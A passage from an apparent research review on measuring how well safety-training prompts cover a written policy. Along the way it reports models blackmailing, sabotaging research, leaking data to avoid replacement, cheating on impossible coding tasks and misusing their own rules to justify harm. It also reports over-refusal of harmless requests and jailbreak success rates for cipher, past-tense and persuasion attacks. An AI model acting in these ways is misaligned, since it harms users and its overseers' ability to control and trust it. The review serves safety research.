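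The results also varied with the embedding model. When Su and colleagues used MiniLM, average pairwise distance was weak at detecting the number of topics and their balance. It did reasonably well at both with a larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With a model trained to represent writing style, the scores could not capture differences in topic at all. A developer may therefore need different embedding models to measure coverage of jailbreak formats and coverage of harms.

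Even coverage and diversity are also different goals. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, point out that texts can be spread evenly and still vary in only a few directions. They select texts by leverage score, which is high for a text that points in a direction the selected set has barely used:

leverage(z) = zᵀ (XᵀX / n + λI)⁻¹ z

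Here z is the candidate's embedding, X holds the embeddings of the n texts already selected, I is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny constant. If the five training prompts are the selected texts, another keylogger request has a leverage of about 1.7 and the fake investment pitch about 8.8. The request for help with self-harm has a leverage of 100,000 if λ is 0.00001, because none of the five prompts' embeddings has a component in the direction of its embedding.

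This method raised the Vendi score of a sample of web pages by 21% compared with random selection, from 168 to 204. Models trained on half of the available pages averaged 48.2% on seven language tests, against 47.7% with random selection. The experiment tested general pretraining, so it provides little evidence about safety. The method also favors anything unusual. A cake recipe could have very high leverage in a set of safety prompts, but adding it would not help the model follow the policy.

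### Similar requests on opposite sides of a clause

Consider three requests that bear on clause 16 of the example policy, which forbids revealing a private person's home address:

| Request | Side of the clause |
|---|---|
| What is the home address of Ana Costa, the company's finance director? | Forbidden |
| What is the office address of Ana Costa, the company's finance director? | Permitted |
| Turn this membership spreadsheet into a public web page (the sheet includes members' home addresses) | Forbidden |

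The two questions differ by one word, so most embedding models would probably place them very close together. The spreadsheet task has a different format and apparent subject, so it would probably be far from both. Of the other two prompts, only the spreadsheet task falls on the same side of the clause as the question about the home address. If the training set contained only that question, nearest-neighbor coverage would still count the office question as covered and the spreadsheet task as missing.

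Treating the office question as covered could do harm, because refusal training can make a model refuse similar harmless requests. A model trained only on refusals refused about 96% of the harmful requests and 64% of the harmless ones in López-Ávila and colleagues' set of paired political requests. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that models are most likely to wrongly refuse harmless prompts when their internal representations of those prompts are close to those of harmful ones.

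Comparing prompts with the text of the clauses doesn't solve the problem. *MCompassRAG* (2026) gives an example from a contract with several neighboring clauses about acquisition proposals. A search for one definition gave the wrong clause a cosine similarity of 0.81 and the right one 0.78. A classifier that also used information about each passage's topics ranked them correctly. A safety policy has the same kind of neighboring clauses, such as a ban on writing malware next to a requirement to explain published vulnerabilities.

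Developers can check how well a particular embedding model separates unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. *Safe-Embed* (2024) used GPT-4 to make five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe prompts by changing a few words, then studied how similar each unsafe prompt was to its closest safe version. If the safe versions typically lie within a distance of 0.1 from the originals, a coverage threshold of 0.4 can't separate the two sides of a clause. Developers can also compare the embeddings with the judgment of the people who wrote the policy. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) describes a similar exercise, in which policy experts arranged material on a physical canvas so that researchers could compare the experts' associations with the embedding model's.

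Labels and embeddings work better together. A developer can count a reference prompt as covered only if a nearby training prompt bears on the same clause and falls on the same side of it. In the small example, this lowers coverage at a threshold of 0.4 from 75% to 50%, because the fake bank email no longer covers the question about bank data. Embeddings can then show how varied the prompts for each clause are. All 30 prompts for clause 16 in the example policy are short English questions about home addresses, so their Vendi score would probably be low even though there are plenty of them.

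### PolicyMem's coverage score

If developers have labeled examples, they can also learn a representation in which safe and unsafe text are farther apart. Researchers usually measure the separation by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen safe and unsafe response in the right order. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested four ordinary embedding models on two sets of human-labeled responses. Scoring each response by its similarity to the average safe response gave an AUROC between 0.457 and 0.545, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Using the difference between the average safe and unsafe responses, which requires examples of both, raised it to between 0.588 and 0.738.

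Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, go further by training the representation itself. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model encodes the description of each policy, which here means a category of harm such as violence.
2. The system turns each encoding into a subspace, a set of eight directions in a 256-dimensional space.
3. It encodes a request together with a model's response as a single vector of length 1 in the same space.
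4. It calculates how much of that vector lies within each policy's subspace, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.
5. The highest of these values is the response's coverage score.

The system learns from labeled examples to place unsafe responses close to the subspaces of the policies they break. Bei and colleagues tested it with 77 policies from five safety datasets. The coverage score separated safe from unsafe responses with an average AUROC of 0.958 (0.929 to 0.996 across the datasets). When they left one dataset and its policies out of training and tested on that dataset, the average AUROC was still 0.930.

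This is strong evidence that the system can classify responses, including some that break policies it was not trained on. The score describes one response at a time, and a high value means that the response resembles a violation. Despite the name, it does not measure how well a prompt set covers a policy. In context distillation, the training responses are supposed to follow the policy, so a training set with excellent refusals for every clause would get lower scores than a set of harmful answers.

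The system might still help with labeling. In a sample of unsafe responses, the values averaged 0.618 for the policies that each response broke and 0.098 for the others, so they are a good guide to the kind of harm. But a prompt set has no responses yet, and Bei and colleagues did not test the system on prompts alone. The labels would also identify broad categories, not clauses.

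## What can probes on held-out policy sections reveal?

Clause counts, category shares and embeddings describe the training prompts but don't show how a gap in them affects the model. A developer can measure that effect by leaving a section of the policy out of training and then testing the model on it. No published study appears to have done this with a written safety policy, but several experiments come close.

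### Leaving out one section

To test the privacy section of the example policy, the developer needs three models with the same starting point. One trains on all 1,000 prompts, one trains on the 970 prompts from the other three sections, and one gets no training on the policy at all. The developer gives all three the same privacy probes and compares their violation rates:

transfer = (v_none − v_out) / (v_none − v_all)

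Here v_none is the rate for the model with no policy training, v_out is the rate for the model trained on all but the privacy prompts, and v_all is the rate for the model trained on all the prompts. Transfer is 0 if training on the other sections didn't change the privacy rate, and 1 if it lowered the rate as much as training that included the privacy prompts. With rates of 45%, 33% and 13%, transfer is 12/32, or 38%.

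The developer needs both comparison models, the untrained model and v_all. The model trained without the privacy prompts complies on 67% of the probes, but this figure alone overstates how well it generalizes, because the untrained model already complies on 55%. Without v_all, the developer can't tell whether the 33% of probes on which the model fails to comply reflect the missing prompts or difficult probes.

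The amount of training also has to match. Leaving out the cyber section would remove 600 of the 1,000 prompts, so a worse result might come from having less training overall. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on 400 prompts drawn from all four sections. The developer should also train each model several times with different random seeds, since chance can shift violation rates by several points.

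The probes should include both requests that each clause forbids and requests that it permits, with results reported separately. A model that learned to refuse requests in three sections may also refuse every request in a held-out privacy section. Its results on forbidden requests would then look like excellent transfer, even though it might violate the policy on permitted requests more often than before training, by refusing them.

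### Removing the prompts or the policy text

One way to hold out a policy section, such as the one on privacy, in context distillation is to remove only the prompts about it. This reproduces an ordinary coverage gap, in which the training prompts miss a section of the policy. The full policy is still in the teacher's context, so the student may learn some of the section's wording if the teacher quotes it in answers to other prompts.

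If the developer also deletes the privacy section from the teacher's text, the student has to rely on the other sections and on earlier training. This version estimates how a model would handle a section that the developer adds to the policy after training. A large difference between the two results would suggest that the student learned a lot from those quotations.

The two versions are the same in a pipeline like that of *STAR-1*, where the teacher sees only the policy for each prompt's own category, so dropping the privacy prompts also removes the privacy policy.

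Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, tried a third arrangement, in which they kept the prompts and deleted the policy text. They trained reasoning models by deliberative alignment, first with all the policies in the teacher's context and then with two of them missing. A judge model counted how many of each student's reasoning traces explicitly discussed each of three policies. These are the counts for the larger student, which has 7 billion parameters:

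| Policies deleted from the teacher's text | Traces on misinformation | Traces on privacy | Traces on sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 148 | 89 |
| Misinformation and privacy | 100 | 88 | 46 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 82 | 206 | 67 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 174 | 106 | 75 |

Deleting a policy always reduced discussion of it but never came close to eliminating it. The deletions also affected discussion of the remaining policy. Deleting the misinformation and privacy policies cut discussion of sexual content by 48%, while deleting the misinformation and sexual content policies raised discussion of privacy by 39%. Some of these changes may be variation between training runs. The counts also measure what the students reasoned about, not how often they broke a policy, so they can't provide a transfer score.

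### A table of transfer

Repeating the test for every section of the example policy takes six models: one trained on everything, one trained on nothing, and four that each miss one section. The violation rates might look like this:

| Section left out of training | Cyber probes | Fraud probes | Self-harm probes | Privacy probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 7% | 5% | 13% |
| Cyber offense | 20% | 8% | 6% | 14% |
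| Fraud | 6% | 11% | 5% | 21% |
| Self-harm | 5% | 7% | 15% | 12% |
| Privacy | 5% | 8% | 5% | 33% |
| All | 40% | 35% | 25% | 45% |

Transfer is 86% for fraud, 57% for cyber offense, 50% for self-harm and 38% for privacy. Removing all the fraud prompts would raise the fraud violation rate by only 4 points, so the developer has more reason to worry about thin coverage of privacy. Leaving out fraud also raises the privacy violation rate from 13% to 21%, so the model apparently learns something about privacy from the fraud prompts, perhaps because many of them involve stolen personal data.

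The table does not show which of the three remaining sections improved results on the held-out one. To find out, the developer would have to train four more models, each on a single section. Working clause by clause would take far more models, since a policy with 225 clauses would need 227.

An average over sections would hide most of the differences between them. In *aiXamine* (2026), a set of safety and security tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst categories was 16.8 points on safety alignment and 23.9 on model and data privacy.

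*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen risk topics from a guard model's training data. On three of the four, the model still did about as well as a version trained on every topic. Transfer between policy sections could be lower. A guard model may be able to recognize an unfamiliar topic as harmful in a general way, but a model that follows a policy also has to know what the policy permits.

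### Leaks between training and probes

Transfer scores are too high if the model has already learned about the held-out section from another source. This can happen when clauses overlap, as with the earlier request for a program that copies an ex-partner's contacts and address. If that request stays in the training set as a cyber prompt, the developer hasn't fully held out the privacy section.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a way to separate two harm categories when studying transfer from one (X) to the other (Y). A judge model gave each example every label that applied. The researchers kept examples of X that were not also examples of Y, checked them by hand, and removed anything belonging to X from the test prompts for Y. They ran a comparison only if at least 50 of these examples of X remained, a minimum that a small policy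 section might not reach.

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided a pool of principles into 125 for training, 16 for testing and 16 for validation. Because the split was random, a test principle could closely resemble a training one. Their additional tests on medical and financial principles are a better check, because those principles came from a separate source. Their models also see the principles when they answer, so the results measure how well a model applies a policy in its context, whereas a context-distilled model has to answer without the policy there.

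Earlier safety training is harder to remove. The 7-billion-parameter model that Pathmanathan and Huang started from already gave safe responses to 80% of their test prompts. When they switched off individual policies in their main system, which generates extra model weights for a chosen set of policies, safety on violent requests fell relatively little. They attribute this to the original model's training. Subtracting from v_none accounts for earlier training, but it makes the score unstable when that training left little room for improvement. If v_none is 8% and v_all is 5%, a one-point change in v_out changes transfer by 33 points.

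As a control, the developer could add an arbitrary rule to the privacy section, such as a ban on naming office receptionists. Earlier training is unlikely to have taught this rule, so if the model follows it after training without the privacy prompts, the rule's wording probably leaked through the teacher's reasoning.

Shared templates can also inflate the results. If the same language model writes the training prompts and the probes from similar instructions, the student may respond to a familiar format instead of the request. *Shieldstral* (2026) tests a guard model that applies policies supplied to it, using a test set built with a different hierarchy of categories and different language models from those used for the training data.

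Developers can check for this problem with a classifier. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* embedded training and test prompts and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. For comparison, it ran the same test on two halves of the training data. For a policy, it would be best to use probes from sections that were in training, because probes from a held-out section should differ in topic regardless of style. If the classifier can barely distinguish the probes from the training prompts, the two sets probably share a style.

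The wording of a probe can also reveal the answer. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that a model that uses only which words appear, without the policy, can solve four of seven public compliance benchmarks. A developer should test such a model on the probes. If it can separate forbidden requests from permitted ones, a student could pass without having learned the clause. Pairs of probes that differ in one relevant detail, such as a home address and an office address, make this less likely.

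### How many probes are enough?

If a model breaks a clause at a rate p, its chance of passing n independent probes without a violation is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Probes, with no violations | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
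| 300 | 1.0% |

If n probes find no failures and n is at least 30, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper limit on the failure rate. A section with 300 probes and five clauses has only 60 probes per clause, so finding no failures in the section supports a limit of 1% overall but about 5% for each clause.

If each of the 225 clauses in Guo and Wolfe's test suite had a true violation rate of 10% and was tested with two or three prompts, about 170 would still show no violations.

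Pooling all 596 prompts gives a more precise result. If one treats the prompts as a random sample, the margin of error for GPT-5 Thinking's 89% compliance is about 2.5 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish it from GPT-4o, at 72%, but probably not from GPT-5.4 Thinking, at 87%.

GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and GPT-4o lowest in almost all of the Model Spec's top-level sections. The gap between them was at least 10 points, and nearly 30 in the section "do the best work". If a section had 60 prompts, the margin of error on a gap between two models would be roughly 14 points, so a 10-point gap could be due to chance. The margin may be smaller because both models answered the same prompts. The consistent ordering across sections is better evidence that the models differ than any single gap.

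These calculations assume independent probes. Suppose a developer makes 300 probes by rewording each of 30 requests ten times, and the results for rewordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The set gives about as much information as 55 independent probes, so if no probe fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 5% instead of 1%.

Comparing models takes more probes than the table of limits suggests. A developer needs about 65 probes per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 13% and 33%, and about 430 per model for the same chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10%.

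### OpenAI's experiments with beneficial traits

In the closest large experiment, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether a small amount of training on good behavior improves a model in situations unlike those in the training data. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, and wrote criteria for a good response.

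The researchers trained one model by reinforcement learning on OpenAI's standard mix of data. They trained a second model from the same starting point with the same amount of computation, but replaced 5% of the mix with the new conversations. The second model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers or OpenAI teams had built independently, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

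In a narrower run, the replacement 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues give exact scores for four evaluations outside health:

| Evaluation (higher is better) | Standard training | With 5% health conversations | Significant |
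|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in the chain of thought | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| Answers to questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No |

Conversely, another run used the new conversations but left out all those about health and science. That model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations. The researchers present its results mainly in a chart of four such evaluations. They give fuller figures for the model trained on all 12 domains, which improved on 9 of 10 health and mental-health evaluations, 7 of them significantly.

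These runs held out subject domains, not policy sections. The researchers report no run that removed a trait, such as truthfulness, and then tested for it. A health conversation that rewards honesty about weak evidence might teach the same trait that a test of cheating in code measures. For the example policy, this is closer to training on a clause in one setting and testing it in another than to leaving the clause out. The researchers acknowledge that the evaluations may share underlying features with the traits and consider this part of their hypothesis.

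Health was held out of the 5%, but OpenAI says it uses health data throughout training, so the domain wasn't new to the model. The baseline model had the same background, so the gains still reflect the added conversations. But the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave in a domain it had never seen.

As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of beneficial traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Any coverage measure based only on prompts would give the two training sets the same score.

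Refusals explain part of the improvement. The model trained on all the domains refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday chats, up from 1.5%. In the cases where neither model refused, scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110. Seven of the 20 directly tested the trained traits. Scores on the other 13 rose by an average of only 0.061, and the gain on a test of scheming was 0.002.

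### Scoring the probes

A developer also has to decide how to combine results from different clauses. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, present a set of measures that work with any written policy. They write four probes for each rule: a direct request, a request embedded in a scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial one. A judge model scores each response as compliant (0), marginal (0.5) or a violation (1). The main score is

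attainment = 1 − (sum of w_i v_i) / (sum of w_i)

where v_i is the average violation score for rule i, and w_i is its severity weight. The weight is 5 if the policy says "must" or "shall", and 1.5 if it says "should". Suppose three of the privacy clauses say "must" and have violation scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, while the other two say "should" and each score 0.5. Attainment is 1 − 4.5/18, or 0.75, compared with 0.68 if all five clauses count equally. In Rhodes and Singer's tests, the ranking of models stayed the same whether they weighted the two kinds of rule equally or made "must" rules count seven times as much.

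The score leaves out responses that don't engage with the probe, so a model can raise its score by refusing difficult requests. For a held-out section, a developer should count it as a violation when the model refuses a permitted request. Rhodes and Singer also excluded 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that AI providers prohibit. Nearly all of these rules came from AI companies' own specifications, so the published scores omit many of the strict refusal rules that a safety policy is likely to contain.

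The four kinds of probe also measure how well compliance holds up under pressure. GPT-4o's attainment fell by 0.213 between the direct and adversarial probes, while two Claude models showed no drop. Training can also affect how well a model holds up. When Jagadeesh and colleagues told their models to act as a bad medical adviser, average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations fell by 0.251 for the baseline and by 0.119 for the model trained on beneficial traits.

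Another measure is stability under rephrasing. Rhodes and Singer propose wording each rule's test in several ways and calculating the share of response pairs that agree on the features that matter. If a model withholds a home address under two phrasings and reveals it under a third, only one of the three pairs agrees, so stability is 33%. A model that always reveals the address would score 100%, so the measure is useful only alongside attainment. Rhodes and Singer have not yet measured stability.

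They also require that a score change by less than 0.05 when only the judge changes. To test this, they had two more judge models score stored responses. Attainment failed the test for most of the models they evaluated, and one model's score varied by 0.216 across the three judges. On the same 40 probes of strict Model Spec rules, GPT-4o's violation rate was 22.5%, 35% or 42.5%, depending on the judge. The ranking of models was much more stable. The two additional judges produced the same ranking, which differed from the original judge's only in the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

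The transfer score is partly protected against this problem, because it doesn't change if a stricter judge raises all three violation rates by the same amount or multiplies them by the same factor. But judges may be stricter mainly on borderline responses, and a model that missed a section in training may give more of those. In Rhodes and Singer's tests, judges agreed on about 84% of responses from the Claude models but only 64% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers think weaker models produce more borderline answers. A developer should therefore have a second judge score the stored responses from all three models, then recalculate transfer.

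## Can a model follow clauses that its training prompts never touched?

Four of the five privacy clauses in the example policy have no training prompts. The developer could write prompts for each of these four, or teach the model why the policy protects privacy and rely on the model to infer what those clauses require. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some support to both approaches, though most tested unfamiliar settings or formats rather than clauses missing from training.

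### Two ways to deal with a gap

The argument for adding prompts is that training shapes behavior mainly in situations like those it contains, so a model is least predictable in situations that training rarely covers. Developers can add prompts that require new kinds of decisions, such as whether an agent should delete a file it doesn't understand. They can also vary the circumstances of familiar decisions, such as the format, length or available tools. Varying the circumstances may help even when they are irrelevant to the policy, because the model is then less likely to tie its behavior to a detail that the training prompts happened to share. Coverage-driven verification is a systematic version of this approach.

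Developers can add prompts only for situations they have thought of. Scenarios written in bulk may also look artificial, and a model that recognizes them may learn to behave well only in tests.

The argument for teaching reasons is that examples rarely point to a single rule. All 30 privacy prompts in the example ask for a private person's home address, and the model learns to refuse. From the same prompts, it might learn to protect people from those who could misuse their information, or to avoid personal data altogether. But when a user asks how to find out what data a company holds about them, a model that learned to protect people will help, and one that learned to avoid personal data will refuse. Explaining that the policy is meant to give people control over their own information would show the model which lesson is right without another prompt. But reasons can be too vague to decide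 hard cases, and a model can use them to argue its way around a rule.

### What models do where prompts are missing

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail by Claude 4 models largely to a gap in safety training, so that the models fell back on behavior learned in pretraining. In their account, Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories often do, with the AI behaving badly.

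The researchers also considered whether chat training had accidentally rewarded the misaligned behavior, or whether training for other abilities had generalized badly. They reject both explanations partly because misaligned behavior kept falling during later reinforcement learning. That run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training for other abilities. In a more direct test, they tried to change the habits themselves by training a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, then on ordinary chats. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but misaligned behavior fell significantly. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

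The researchers also broadened the prompts by adding unused tool definitions to the chat environments and making the system prompts more complex and varied. The model then showed a "small but significant" improvement on tests of agents. Because they made both changes at once, the tool definitions may not explain all of the gain.

Safety training in the missing setting can have a large effect. In *AgentAlign* (2025), safety training built for agents raised one model's refusal rate on harmful agent tasks from 52.8% to 88.6%. Its score on harmless tasks also rose, from 45.9% to 53.5%, so the model had not simply become more reluctant to act.

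Training on other subjects can also change how a model handles a clause that no prompt covers. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data is appropriate, such as publishing research data so that others can check it. They then asked the models about cases where privacy matters, such as data from the users of a mobile app. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before fine-tuning to 11.9–31.2% afterwards, although every training example was appropriate in its own context.

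The researchers tried several remedies, and the results mostly favor adding prompts:

| Remedy | Effect on privacy answers |
|---|---|
| Up to 4,000 general safety examples in training | No reliable improvement |
| 50 training examples of good answers about privacy | Misalignment back to its original level |
| An instruction to consider the context, added at test time | A reduction of up to 6 points |
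| Good answers to similar questions, shown at test time | Misalignment almost eliminated |

In the researchers' other two subject areas, gender equality and physical safety, the instruction sometimes made the results worse. Stating a general principle therefore helped less than showing relevant examples, at least for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. But it is hard to know which examples to add. Bakman and colleagues knew where to look for the problem because they wrote their test questions to resemble the training questions. That resemblance probably also made the problem more severe than usual. They found the same effect, though smaller, with 391 examples selected from an existing instruction dataset.

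The proposed mechanism is a reason to be cautious about measuring coverage by similarity. The privacy questions and the training questions had similar representations in the original model, so fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. A developer who measured distance in that space would have found training prompts close to the privacy questions and might have counted the questions as covered, even though training on those prompts caused the problem.

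### Why refusals failed on unfamiliar attacks

Research on jailbreaks provided early evidence that the training responses matter as well as the prompts. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, February 2025) introduced a method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models on 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 helpful ones. One version learned to refuse the harmful requests directly, while the other learned to reason about each request, check its reasoning for safety and then refuse. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning under a set of guidelines, which the researchers removed before training, as in context distillation.

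They then tested both versions on plain harmful requests and on requests disguised in ways that the training prompts had not used. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat (collected jailbreaks) | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Self Cipher (a pretend code) | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
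| Request put in the past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasive argument | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |

More prompts of the same kind did not reliably help the models trained on refusals. When the researchers increased the harmful requests from 800 to 5,000 and the helpful ones from 2,500 to 30,000, three of the four disguised attacks succeeded more often against the 8-billion-parameter refusal model. All four succeeded less often against the version that learned to reason.

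Wang and colleagues concluded that direct refusals are so easy to learn that the model relies on superficial features of the request. The refusal-trained model's internal representations clearly separated plain harmful requests from helpful ones, but mixed disguised requests in with the helpful ones. They also argue that the model already contained the knowledge needed to refuse. When they sampled up to 128 responses to each attack and used the best one, the success rate of disguised attacks fell by an average of 60%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that gives a safe answer only 2% of the time has about a 92% chance of giving at least one in 128 tries.

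Two other methods, which directly train a model's internal representations, reduced the success rate of persuasive attacks to 2% and 4%, compared with 26% for the reasoning method on the same starting model. The guidelines described how to reason and contained no policy on particular harms, so the experiment tested familiar kinds of harm in unfamiliar forms.

### Anthropic's experiments with better answers

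Kutasov and colleagues compared different responses to similar prompts in a setting closer to current use. Their tests, called honeypots, give an AI a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The rates below are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
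| Scenarios like the tests, with answers that avoid the unethical action | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of such scenarios and reasoned answers | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In every set of scenarios that resembled the tests, the researchers kept only answers that avoided the unethical action. To get better reasoning, they added a short instruction to the system prompt while sampling, then removed it before training. In the best version, they told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, act openly, work within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. This is context distillation with a paragraph instead of a full policy. Some comparisons gave similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts,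 so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap.

The advice dataset differs more from the tests. The user faces the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defenses should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude suggests ways to speed up the response, but leaves the threshold to the people responsible for the grid. The researchers made the dataset as follows:

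1. Claude derived principles from its constitution that were relevant to the behavior they wanted to prevent.
2. It wrote scenarios to test each principle and turned them into prompts.
3. It reviewed and rewrote the prompts.
4. It answered them with an instruction to follow the constitution.
5. It rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view.

Skipping the prompt rewrite raised the misalignment rate from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Skipping the answer rewrite raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no additional training. The prompts covered the same subjects in both cases.

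The researchers interpret their results as evidence that reasons matter more than actions. The ablation alone doesn't establish this, because rewriting an answer to fit the constitution could change its advice, tone and accuracy along with its reasoning. Because the dataset began with the principles most relevant to the tests, the results show that a model can apply what it learns as an adviser when it acts as an agent, but not that it can follow a principle that no prompt addressed.

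The model trained on the advice dataset also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on a broader automated assessment, ahead of models trained on either the small or the large set of scenarios like the tests. The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

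### Teaching the policy through documents

Developers can also explain a policy to a model before they train it on any prompts about that policy. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning on example conversations. This stage trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss its specification.

The first experiment showed that documents can change what a model learns from identical examples. It used two specifications that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One said that good things should be affordable, and the other cited a preference for American culture. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on documents about a different specification, then on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer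 cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The effect appears to be less dependable in other models. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment with six models and pointed out that the documents might shift a model's values by themselves, without changing what it learns from the conversations. To separate the two, they calculated

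interaction = T(documents and conversations) − T(conversations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

T measures how strongly the model shows the value in question. A positive interaction means that documents and conversations together raise T by more than the sum of their separate effects. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero.

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious problem. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, which explains, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning conversations had only one turn, but in the tests the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger.

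| Model | Before training on the specification | Deliberative alignment | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of misaligned actions, and the deliberative alignment baseline includes only that method's supervised stage. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and confirmed the large gap for Qwen2.5, with 48% for the baseline and 3% with documents. The gap for Qwen3 was smaller, at 14% and 11%.

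More fine-tuning data can sometimes make up for the missing documents. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples, Qwen3 reached a rate near zero whether it was trained on reasoned answers alone or also on the documents. With the documents, it needed only about a tenth as much fine-tuning data to get similar results. For Qwen2.5, adding the documents had as much effect as using 40 times more fine-tuning data. Teaching reasons may reduce the number of prompts a developer needs, although the test was too easy to show whether an advantage remains at large scale.

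Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, went further by training small add-on components for language models on synthetic documents that reflected a constitution but contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks. The components still improved the models' defenses against jailbreaks, especially in long conversations. Increasing a component's strength improved the defense further but made the model less likely to help with harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from the model helping less in general.

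### More rules or more reasons

*Model Spec Midtraining* also contains the closest direct comparison of broader rules with deeper ones. It compares three specifications that share the same five core rules. The first only states the rules, the second also explains the values and motivations behind each one, and the third divides each rule into many subrules and is as long as the second. The researchers trained Qwen models on documents and conversations for each version, using the same number of tokens.

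Both longer versions led to less misaligned behavior than the basic one. The researchers also measured what they call policy misuse, in which the model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Giving reasons reduced policy misuse more than giving subrules did, which is evidence against the worry that explanations help a model argue its way around a rule. But policy misuse is only one kind of bad reasoning, and the study covers five rules and one family of tests. It also compares two ways of writing a policy, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer spent the same effort on a wider range of prompts.

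Clause coverage would not reflect either improvement. In the example, adding 20 subrules that have no prompts yet would halve the score from 80% to 40%, even if the longer policy made the model safer. Adding a reason to every clause would leave the score at 80%.

### Rules a model has read about but never practiced

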